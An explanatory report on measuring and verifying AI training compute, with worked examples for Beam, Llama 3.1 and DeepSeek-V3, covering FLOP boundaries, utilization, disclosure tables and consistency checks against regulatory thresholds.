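There is little disagreement about number formats. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum, Epoch, and Erben and colleagues all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues explain that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. Switching from BF16 to FP8 can therefore halve the chip-hours without changing the total.

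Equal counting is harder to apply to unusual designs. BitNet, for example, replaces multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest dividing the usual estimate for such a model by about 38, but they derived that number from energy savings, so the result is not a count of operations.

Two smaller conventions can also change the total. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch counts this as two operations to match how manufacturers state chip speeds, and a developer that counted it as one would report half the total. Developers also sometimes delete intermediate results to free up memory and recalculate them later. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out these repeated calculations because they don't make the model more capable.

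### One run, four totals

The table below applies four boundaries to an invented model whose developer used a larger teacher model to write some of the training data. Figures are in 10^25 FLOP.

| Work | Pre-training only | All training of the final model | Commission's rules | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
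| Generating private synthetic data | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | – | 12.0 |
| Failed runs and experiments | – | – | – | 4.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 26.5 |

The first column resembles Epoch's main figure, and the second is close to what Erben and colleagues propose. The highest total is nearly four times the lowest. Two of the totals are below 10^26 FLOP and two are above, so the developer could truthfully claim at most 10^26 FLOP under one boundary and at least 10^26 FLOP under another.

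California's definition of a frontier model covers later training but doesn't mention synthetic data. The second column therefore follows the most natural reading of the definition, which would put this model outside the law. If California adopted the Commission's rules, the law would cover the same model. If every figure were divided by ten, the choice between these two counts would also determine whether the model exceeded the EU's threshold.

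Sam McCandlish's statement about Claude has this problem. His figure includes the later stages of training, which rules out the first column, but he didn't say whether Anthropic also counted the compute used to generate synthetic data.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known confusion over a boundary concerns money rather than FLOP. In its technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek (2024) gave a training cost of $5.576 million. It got this figure by multiplying chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

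| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said the total covered only the official training of V3 and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see what difference it makes.) DeepSeek also used outputs from one of its R1 models to teach V3 to reason, but the cost table has no separate line for training that model or generating its outputs.

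When R1 became famous in January 2025, many commentators repeated the $5.6 million as the cost of building DeepSeek's AI, and some attached it to R1 itself. They compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on research, staff and data centres. A fair comparison would have used the cost of a single American model's final training run. The figure was also an estimate based on an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, not a bill DeepSeek had paid. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same work would have come to $8.4 million.

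DeepSeek is only slightly to blame for the confusion. The report states the exclusion right after the dollar figure in its introduction, although its abstract gives the chip-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning the exclusion. The confusion also mattered more for cost than it would have for the EU's threshold. By the usual formula, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so generating private synthetic data would have had to take about twice that much to bring the total to the threshold of 10^25.

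### Stating the boundary

A developer can prevent most of this confusion by giving a figure for each stage it counts and naming what it leaves out. Readers can then work out the total under a narrower boundary, and can see what is missing for a wider one. For the invented model above, one sentence would be enough:

> "Up to its release on 1 March 2027, this model took 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training took 7.0 × 10^25, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 2.0 × 10^25 (including the model's own attempts), and generating private synthetic data took 1.5 × 10^25 (including discarded data). No base model was reused. The total counts all number formats equally and each multiply-add as two operations. It excludes training the teacher or reward models, failed runs, experiments, evaluations and repeated calculations."

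## Calculating the total from the model and from the hardware

There are two standard ways to calculate training compute. One is to calculate how many operations the training required from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The other is to multiply the number of operations the chips could have done during the training run by the share they achieved.

Developers rarely publish enough to calculate total training compute from both the model and the hardware. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an exception. It gives the parameters, tokens, chips, days and utilization for pre-training Beam, an open-weight language model, so anyone can do both calculations.

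### Six operations per parameter per token

The first method uses a short formula:

> training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting the operations a computer performs with one parameter to process one token. Two of them occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter, then adds the result to a running sum of the products from other parameters.

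In the backward pass, the computer calculates how to reduce the error, starting at the model's output and going back through the layers, the groups of parameters that act one after another. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, and uses that result in the previous layer's calculations. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter, bringing the total to six.

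Adjusting the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but the computer does this only once per batch of tokens. Beam's batches held about 50 million tokens, so this added very little arithmetic per token.

For Beam's pre-training, the formula gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a smaller example from the European Commission, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The same formula reproduces its reported total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

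### When the formula needs adjusting

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters called experts, and each token passes through only eight experts in each of those layers. The model has 501 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Someone who calculated training compute from all 501 billion would get 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 21 times too high and well over the EU's threshold.

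Even the active count can include parameters that need no arithmetic. Beam has a table that stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and looking up a list takes no multiplication. The table has about 0.8 billion parameters, and the layer sizes in Reflection's report imply that the active count of 23.4 billion includes them. Excluding them lowers the compute total by about 3%, to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, also subtracts such parameters.

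The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in its context (the text it can take into account at once). This work grows with the length of the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the following number of operations for each training token:

> 12 × layers × width × context length

For a model with 100 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 10,240 (the number of values that represent each token inside the model), attention adds 13% to the total with a context of 8,000 tokens and about 210% with 128,000. Both figures are too high for most language models, which compare a token only with earlier ones and so do about half the attention work.

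The correction has usually been small because developers do most of their training on shorter texts. Erben and colleagues put it at about 6% for Llama 3.1 405B. Reflection puts it at about 2% for Beam's pre-training, partly because five of every six attention layers attend to only the last 512 tokens.

The token count has to include repeated passes through the same data.

Sometimes a developer trains only part of a model. For example, it might teach a language model to handle images by adding new parameters and freezing the old ones. Erben and colleagues count four operations instead of six for each frozen parameter, because the computer passes the error back through it but doesn't calculate how to change it. If a developer freezes 90 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters, the total falls by 30%.

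### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts at the tasks add to the count. Generating them takes a forward pass and no backward pass, so it costs about two operations per active parameter for each token. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, therefore uses two token counts:

> compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens used in updates

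If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, the total is eight operations per parameter per token. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each attempt to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one. That adds two operations, for a total of ten.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the eight-operation version to a small run. A model with 7 billion parameters makes eight attempts at each problem, with an average length of 3,000 tokens, so it generates 24,000 tokens per problem:

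- Generating the attempts takes 2 × 7 billion × 24,000, or 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP.
- Updating the model takes 6 × 7 billion × 24,000, or 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP.

The total is about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per problem, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP over 500 rounds of 128 problems each. Counting only the updates would miss a quarter of this.

Counting only the updates would miss more of the compute if the developer discarded some attempts. For example, if it trains on only one in four of the generated tokens, generation takes eight operations per parameter for each token used and the update takes six, so the count misses 57% of the total.

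This correction may matter more as compute budgets grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small chess models with different mixes of pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's share of the best mix rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. This is weak evidence about the largest language models, but Beam's training is consistent with the trend. Its main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip-hours of its pre-training.

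### Chips, time and peak rate

The second method multiplies four figures:

> training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak rate × utilization

Epoch AI demonstrates it on ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to generate images. OpenAI said that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the time into seconds: 2,500 × 86,400 is 2.16 × 10^8 chip-seconds.
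2. Multiply by the V100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This gives 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP.
3. Multiply by a utilization of 30%. This gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI had published neither the number format nor the utilization, so Epoch had to assume both. It assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company training a big model in 2020 would probably have used the faster format. The total would be 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP at 20% utilization and 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP at 50%.

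A wrong guess about the format can cause a larger error. For a medical model called MedBERT, Epoch estimates that not knowing the format, or whether training used the chip's fastest circuits, could change the result by a factor of four.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip reaches its peak rate only if its arithmetic circuits are busy all the time. But they often wait for numbers from memory, and memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

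Large runs also lose time because the chips have to exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts this loss at around 10–15% on 64 chips for one common way of dividing the work. If a developer splits a model's layers between groups of chips, some groups also sit idle while they wait for others to finish, which can waste another 15–25%. On a 512-chip cluster, assigning a job to scattered machines can also make it two or three times slower.

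Beam's pre-training lasted 21.9 days and had to be restarted 103 times after interruptions. After a typical restart, training took 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days.

Goodput is the share of a run's total time spent on training steps the developer kept. Beam's was 77%. The rest went to interruptions, other uses of the cluster and work that engineers discarded when they returned to an earlier saved copy of the model. Erben and colleagues thought breakdowns had little effect on compute estimates, citing a loss of about 1% for Llama 3. Beam's experience suggests the effect varies a lot between runs.

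With these figures, the hardware calculation for Beam's pre-training is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 6,144 chips × 21.9 days | 1.16 × 10^10 chip-seconds |
| × peak rate of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| × average utilization of 18% | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| × goodput of 77% | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The total calculated from the hardware is about 10% higher than the total from parameters and tokens. An outsider who knew only the chips and the number of days, and assumed 40% utilization, would have calculated 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly three times too high and just over the EU's threshold.

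The close match between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Reflection calculated utilization by multiplying six operations per active parameter by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the peak rate. The hardware method multiplies utilization by the peak rate, which mostly undoes that division. The match shows that Reflection's token count is consistent with its speed and schedule, but it can't reveal a mistake in the number of operations per token.

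### Different meanings of utilization

Utilization normally counts only the operations the model requires. Hardware utilization counts every operation the chip performs, so it is higher if the chip repeats work. Chips most often repeat work to save memory, by recomputing values instead of storing them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Nvidia in which the training software for a model that generates images and videos reported 26% utilization, while counters on the chips showed 34%. When the engineers included recomputation, the software's figure rose to 33%. Most of the remaining difference probably came from padding, since chips multiply numbers in blocks of fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros.

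The European Commission leaves out recomputation, so the lower figure is the right one to compare with its threshold. The figure calculated from the hardware would have overstated the total by about 30%.

The number format also changes the percentage. An H100's peak rate is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, its utilization is about 40% of the 16-bit peak but about 20% of the 8-bit peak. A reader who combined the 40% with the 8-bit peak would double the total. This mistake is easy to make because some tools, including *CCL-Bench*, always divide by the 16-bit peak.

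Many runs mix number formats. For these, Pedersen and colleagues use an average peak weighted by how long each part of the work would take at full speed. If half the operations on an H100 use 16-bit numbers and half use 8-bit, this average is 1.32 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The simple average of the two peaks, 1.48 × 10^15 FLOP/s, is too high because the slower 16-bit operations take up more of the time.

They also monitored a run on 6,144 chips that sometimes switched from mixed formats to 16-bit numbers alone. The chips did about as much useful arithmetic per second as before, but utilization rose because the peak for 16-bit numbers was lower. A developer can avoid these problems by publishing the average FLOP/s each chip achieved, which readers can multiply by chip-seconds to get the total.

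Sometimes the utilization a developer reports is wrong. One job at Nvidia had a reported utilization of 54%, which made it look like one of the company's most efficient, but the chips' counters showed 26%. The model compressed its data before sending it to the experts, and the software had counted operations as if it didn't. The corrected utilization was 18%, so anyone who had used the original figure to calculate the total would have got a result roughly three times too high.

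### What recent runs report

Epoch describes 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%. Several recent figures are at the bottom of these ranges or below them:

| Training | Utilization |
|---|---|
| Beam pre-training, when running steadily | 21% |
| Beam pre-training, average including slow restarts | 18% |
| Beam, later training with contexts of 32,000 tokens | 13.7% |
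| Beam, later training with contexts of 512,000 tokens | 7.7% |
| 608 training jobs on H100s at Nvidia in 2025, average | 25% |
| – 49 of these jobs, on 1,024 chips each | 35% |
| – 9 of these jobs, on 5,888 chips each | 14% |

The Nvidia jobs came from one research group and included many small experiments, so they may be weak evidence of how well a leading lab runs its most expensive training. The average also includes some jobs with faulty operation counts. Still, anyone who assumes 40% for an unfamiliar run could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

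There isn't much older data to compare these figures with. Epoch AI's analysis of the growth in training compute included utilization estimates for only 22 models. Their utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, a trend that neither Beam nor the Nvidia jobs seem to follow.

Beam's 7.7% is low partly because Reflection leaves attention out of its percentages. This omission makes little difference in pre-training but a large one with long contexts. If a single document filled the 512,000-token context, attention would more than double the operations per token. The chips were therefore probably doing more useful work than the percentage implies. The effect on Beam's total is small because this stage covered only 100 billion tokens.

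For reinforcement learning, a utilization figure may cover only part of the work. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that the VERL software package reports utilization only for updates. That figure leaves out generation, which usually takes a similar amount of compute. *ThunderSync* (2026) also counts only the operations in updates but divides by the length of the whole round, including when the training chips are waiting for new attempts. If updates take a third of each round, a run with 30% utilization by VERL's definition has 10% by *ThunderSync*'s.

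Neither definition covers the chips that only generate text, which can be most of the chips in a run. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for every training chip, so only 16–20% of the chips ran updates.

Reflection's table of utilization figures has no entry for this run. At 5% utilization, the run would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and Beam's total would stay below the EU's threshold, but at 18% it would have taken 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and put the total over.

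The first method makes the lower total more plausible. The model made a little over 100 million attempts during the run. At eight operations per parameter per token, those attempts would have to average around 350,000 tokens each for Beam to exceed 10^25 FLOP, which seems unlikely. Knowing the average length of an attempt would settle the question much better than guessing the utilization.

### What a developer needs to publish

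For the calculation from the model and its data, a developer needs to publish five figures for each stage of training. If it leaves one out, readers have to make an assumption:

| Figure | Likely assumption if missing | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | All parameters are active | 21 times too high for Beam |
| Tokens processed, counting repeats | One pass through the dataset | Half the true total if there were two passes |
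| Context length, with the number and width of layers | Attention is negligible | 2–6% too low in ordinary pre-training, but more than half with very long contexts |
| Frozen parameters | The developer trained every parameter | Up to 50% too high |
| Tokens generated in reinforcement learning, as well as those used in updates | No generation | 25% too low if training uses every token, 57% if it uses a quarter |

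The hardware calculation needs these figures:

| Figure | Likely assumption if missing | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for each type of chip | A guess based on the size of the cluster and the length of the run | No fixed limit |
| Number format, and the peak rate used | 16-bit numbers | A factor of two if training used 8-bit numbers |
| Average utilization | 40% | 2.2 times too high for Beam's pre-training |
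| Goodput | No lost time | 1.3 times too high for Beam's pre-training |
| Whether utilization includes recomputation | It doesn't | Up to a third too high |

Errors in the same direction multiply, which is how an outsider could overestimate Beam's pre-training by a factor of almost three.

Epoch prefers to calculate from the model when it has enough information, because hardware utilization is hard to guess. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators. It works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. The difference makes sense because regulators, unlike the public, can ask for utilization records. But chip records don't show what each operation was for. If the same chips trained and tested a model, a regulator would struggle to exclude the testing as the Commission's rules require.

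Erben and colleagues also suggest calculating the total both ways and taking the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower number. That is risky near a threshold. If the two methods gave 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold, while the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25, just above it. For an at-most claim, it would be safer to use the higher result.

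## Testing whether the published figures agree

A training run has only one total, so the calculation from the model and the calculation from the hardware should give the same answer. Setting them equal links five quantities:

> 6 × active parameters × training tokens ≈ chip-seconds × peak rate × utilization

Readers can solve for any one of the five quantities if a developer publishes the other four, and they can test whether the two sides of the equation match if it publishes all five.

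Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is an example of the first case. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of Epoch AI's estimates, lists its 340 billion parameters, 9 trillion training tokens, up to 6,144 H100 chips and utilization of 41–42%. The missing figure is the length of the run, and the two sides match if it lasted about 84 days. That length is plausible, but it doesn't confirm the other figures, because almost any four figures have a fifth that fits. Solving for a missing figure shows that another is false only if the answer is absurd, such as utilization of 140%.

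If a developer also states its total compute, readers can run a second, simpler test by redoing the multiplication. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists parameters, tokens and calculated totals for 13 small models. Twelve of the totals match their inputs, apart from rounding. For the other model, Tri-7B, 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but the table lists 9.3 × 10^22. The higher total would be right for a model with 7.75 billion parameters, so the parameter count was probably rounded down after the total was calculated. Most disagreements between published figures probably have similarly harmless causes.

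### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model for a full test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report, gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total Meta states.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, a separate document that covers all three sizes of the model, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B version. At the 16-bit peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, those hours could supply 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run achieved about 35% of the peak. But the technical report lists higher utilization: 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips with very long texts.

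There are at least three possible reasons for the gap:

- **Attention.** The factor of six leaves out most of this work. Nvidia, which publishes a benchmark for training this model, counts 2.65 × 10^12 operations per token instead of 2.43 × 10^12. That raises the implied utilization from 35% to 38%. Nvidia's count includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use, and leaving those out gives about 36%.
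- **Lost time.** Meta reports that it spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If the chip-hours include the rest, a run with 41% utilization and 90% useful time would appear to have 37%.
- **Extra tokens.** Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of long texts near the end. The report is ambiguous about whether the 15.6 trillion includes them. If it doesn't, the total rises by 5%, to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

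The first two explanations are enough to account for the gap, so the figures pass the test. All three together could account for slightly more than the gap, depending on how much time Meta lost. The test therefore can't show which explanations are right, or rule out a few per cent of unreported work.

Confirming each input at its source before running the test helps avoid false conclusions. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that the 405B model took 39.3 million chip-hours and 16.55 trillion tokens. The first figure is the total for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. The second is the amount of data that Meta's scaling formula recommended for a model with 402 billion parameters, not the amount Meta used. These inputs imply a utilization of 29%, which might lead a reader to conclude wrongly that Meta had hidden something. The article also quotes Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although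 405 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens give 4.0 × 10^25.

The smaller Llama models do worse on the test. The model card gives their token count only as "15T+", so the calculation below uses 15 trillion for both:

| Model | H100-hours | Six × parameters × tokens | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% |
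| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 35% |

Attention is a larger share of the computation in small models, but counting all of it would raise the 8B model's figure only to about 18%. Meta may have run the small models less efficiently, trained them on far more than 15 trillion tokens, or included other work in their chip-hours. I don't think we can tell which from the published figures.

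### Steps and energy

Two further equations bring in other figures that developers sometimes publish:

> training tokens = tokens per batch × number of steps
>
> energy = chips × power per chip × time × overheads

A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters, made after processing one batch of tokens. Meta's batches for the 405B model held 4 million tokens at the start, 8 million until the model had processed 2.87 trillion, and 16 million after that. The technical report also describes a 1.2-million-step schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Completing that schedule with these batch sizes would take 16.3 trillion tokens, or 17.3 trillion if "4M" means 4 × 2^20, as it often does in computing. Both totals are above the reported 15.6 trillion, but Meta may have ended the run before completing the schedule. Outsiders could check the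 reported total much more precisely if they knew how many steps were actually taken.

The same arithmetic reveals a probable misprint. The report says Meta gradually reduced the learning rate to zero over the last "40M" tokens. With batches of 16 million tokens, that would take two and a half steps, too few for a gradual reduction. Meta used 40 billion tokens for a similar phase in experiments with its 8B model, so "M" should probably be "B". The correction makes almost no difference to the total.

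For the energy test, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by about 1.08 to cover cooling and other losses in the data centre. An H100's rated power is 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours would take 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone and about 42 in total. An electricity meter reading of 35 gigawatt-hours would fit Meta's chip-hours well, since chips often draw less than their rated power, but a reading of 80 would be too high.

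Meta published no meter reading. Its model card estimates carbon emissions, but these can't be used to check the reported chip-hours. They come to 288 tonnes per million chip-hours for the 8B model, 291 for the 70B and 290 for the 405B. These ratios are so close that Meta almost certainly calculated emissions by multiplying the chip-hours by a constant, so the two figures would agree even if the chip-hours were wrong.

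In the Hugging Face discussion *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, the user mrchrisadams asked how Meta had calculated the training emissions and noted that the paper Meta linked to seemed to be about Google. The discussion also quotes the method for Llama 2, which used the chips' rated power and left out the servers, network and cooling.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak 16-bit rate as the H100. Together, these figures imply 35% utilization.

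V3's training did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilization was only 17%.

In a later paper, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, published measurements of V3's training speed on 2,048 chips. They allow several more checks:

| Check | Calculated | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day, from 62.9 million per batch and 19.926 seconds per step | 272.8 billion | 272.8 billion |
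| Days to process 14.8 trillion tokens | 54 | "less than two months" |
| Chip-hours on 2,048 chips | 2.667 million | 2.664 million |
| Utilization, at six operations per parameter per token | 34.6% | 38.9% |
| Utilization, at 250 billion operations per token | 39.0% | 38.9% |

The last row accounts for the gap in the row above it. Six operations for each of 37 billion parameters makes 222 billion operations per token, but Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion, mainly because they include attention. Using their figure, V3's pre-training took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They also give a utilization of 43.7%, which counts the unused half of attention. Honest utilization figures for the same run can differ by nearly five points depending on whether they include that half.

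The match in chip-hours is probably not separate evidence for the token count. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. It seems likely that DeepSeek calculated the total this way, from a measured speed, instead of adding up the hours in its logs. If so, overstating the tokens by 20% would also have overstated the hours by 20%, and every row of the table that compares them would still match.

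The stage that extended the length of text V3 could handle provides a better test, because its hours don't follow from the same speed. It had 1,000 steps with 1,920 texts of 32,000 tokens each, then 1,000 steps with 480 texts of 128,000 tokens each, for a total of about 126 billion tokens. It took 119,000 chip-hours, about five times as many per token as pre-training. Most of this increase is explained by attention, which takes more computation per token on longer texts. Scaling up the attention computation implied by Zhao and colleagues' figures gives an average of about 830 billion operations per token, 3.3 times as many as in pre-training. That puts the stage's utilization at about 25%, which is believable for such long texts.

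A developer can help readers by marking each figure as measured or calculated, because two measured figures that agree to within 10% are better evidence than two calculated ones that agree exactly.

### How errors combine

Suppose an outsider estimates a total from the hardware, and each input could be too high or too low by the following factors:

- chip-hours: 1.2
- utilization: 1.5
- share of time lost to interruptions: 1.1

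If all three errors point the same way, the total is off by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1, or about two. Usually some of them partly cancel. For unrelated errors, the standard method is to take the logarithm of each factor, add the squares of the logarithms, take the square root of the sum and exponentiate the result. This gives a factor of 1.6.

The combined error depends mostly on the largest individual error. Publishing exact chip-hours would reduce the combined error only from 1.6 to 1.5, while publishing utilization instead would reduce it to 1.2. A developer willing to release one more figure should therefore choose the one outsiders find hardest to guess, which for the hardware calculation is usually utilization.

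An outsider who doesn't know the number format should calculate two totals, one for each likely format, and give a range for both.

The same method shows how large a false claim must be for the test to detect it. Suppose a reader can calculate the total to within a factor of 1.2 from the hardware and, given uncertainty about attention, to within 1.1 from the model. The two totals could then differ by a factor of about 1.25 even if all the published figures were true. A developer that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could falsify the figures on one side of the equation to give 9.6 × 10^25, just below California's threshold, and the gap would look like ordinary error.

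### What each set of disclosures allows

The table assumes that the developer states a total in every case, along with the other figures listed. The errors are rough estimates and apply to the reader's own calculation for an ordinary pre-training run.

| Published with the total | What readers can do | Likely error | Would a false total show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Compare it with an estimate from the model's abilities | A factor of 2 on average, sometimes 5 | Only if it is wrong by several times |
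| Active parameters and training tokens | Recalculate the total from the model | 5–15%, mostly from attention | Yes, unless the developer also falsified the tokens |
| Chip-hours and type of chip | Calculate an upper limit and a rough total | A factor of 2 or 3 | Only if it is far too low or above the limit |
| Chip-hours, number format and utilization | Recalculate the total from the hardware | 10–30% | Yes, unless the developer chose the utilization to fit |
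| All of these, plus context length, steps, lost time and metered energy | Calculate the total both ways and compare | About 10% | Yes, unless the developer made all the figures agree |

The error in the first row comes from Epoch AI, which used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose totals were known. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

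The second row is the most efficient option for a reader who trusts the developer, because it requires only two figures. It is also why totals for open-weight models are usually fairly reliable. But it provides no evidence about what the chips did.

Chip-hours alone set an upper limit on compute, as they did for gpt-oss, so they are more useful for at-most claims than the size of the error suggests. A run that took fewer than 28 million H100-hours in a 16-bit format must have used less than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its utilization. For an 8-bit format, the limit is 14 million H100-hours. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours across all stages, which gives an upper limit just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the 16-bit peak but twice the threshold at the 8-bit peak. Calculating compute from DeepSeek's figures for parameters and tokens puts V3 clearly below the threshold.

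To compare the model with the hardware, readers need at least the total compute, active parameters, training tokens, chip-hours, chip type and number format. They can then calculate utilization and check whether it is plausible. This is a loose test, since anything from about 15% to 55% might be plausible. A published utilization figure makes the test stricter only if the developer measured it separately, for example with counters on the chips. Reflection instead calculated Beam's utilization from tokens and time.

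### What released weights confirm

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and would notice if the developer had exaggerated its size. The count for Meta's 405B model can be calculated from the layer sizes in Meta's report. Each of the 126 layers has about 570 million parameters for attention and 2.62 billion in the block that processes each token separately, which makes 401.6 billion across all the layers. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add 4.2 billion, for a total of 405.8 billion.

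In a mixture-of-experts model, the files also show how many parameters are active. V3 has 58 layers with 257 experts each, and every expert has 44 million parameters, so the experts account for 656 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or 23 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts of the model add 14 billion, for a total of 37 billion active parameters.

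Outsiders can use the weights to check only the released model, and a developer might train a larger model and remove parts of it before release. DeepSeek trained V3 with an extra module that learned to predict one more token ahead, and designed it so that users could discard it after training. This module adds little compute, but removing half of a model's layers could hide much of the compute used in training.

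The files don't record how many tokens the model learned from. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up the same space after one trillion tokens as after 15 trillion. It would almost certainly perform better after 15 trillion, but performance also depends on data quality and the training method, so it gives only a very rough estimate of the token count.

To count the tokens, outsiders would need the training data and a record of how often the developer repeated each part. Llama 3.1's report describes the data as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but outsiders can't derive the total of 15.6 trillion tokens from those percentages. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the report has no details about the training data.

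### Figures invented to agree

All these tests check figures against one another, so a careful liar can pass them. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to claim less than 10^26. It needs to change only two of its inputs:

| Figure | True | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Training tokens | 83 trillion | 50 trillion |
| H100-hours | 105 million | 63 million |
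| Utilization, 16-bit | 40% | 40% |
| Total | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |

A developer could understate its compute by 40%, reduce the reported number of steps and energy by the same proportion, and the published figures would still agree. Having to publish more figures would make the lie more work and give more employees a chance to notice it, but checking the figures against each other still wouldn't reveal it.

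Outsiders therefore need to observe for themselves at least one figure that the developer changed. Releasing the weights wouldn't help in this example, because the parameter count is true. A cloud provider's invoice for 105 million chip-hours would reveal the lie, as would a meter reading that matched those hours.

Outsiders who know a model's design can already measure its training speed by building a copy, training it for a few minutes on rented chips and timing the steps. Nvidia's benchmark does this for Llama 3.1 405B with made-up data. On 2,304 H100s, the model trains on about 467,000 tokens a second in a 16-bit format, or 202 per chip. At that speed, Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would take 21 million chip-hours. Meta's reported 31 million is believable for a run on seven times as many chips with older software. A claim of 10 million would have been impossible in that format because it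 implies more than 100% utilization.

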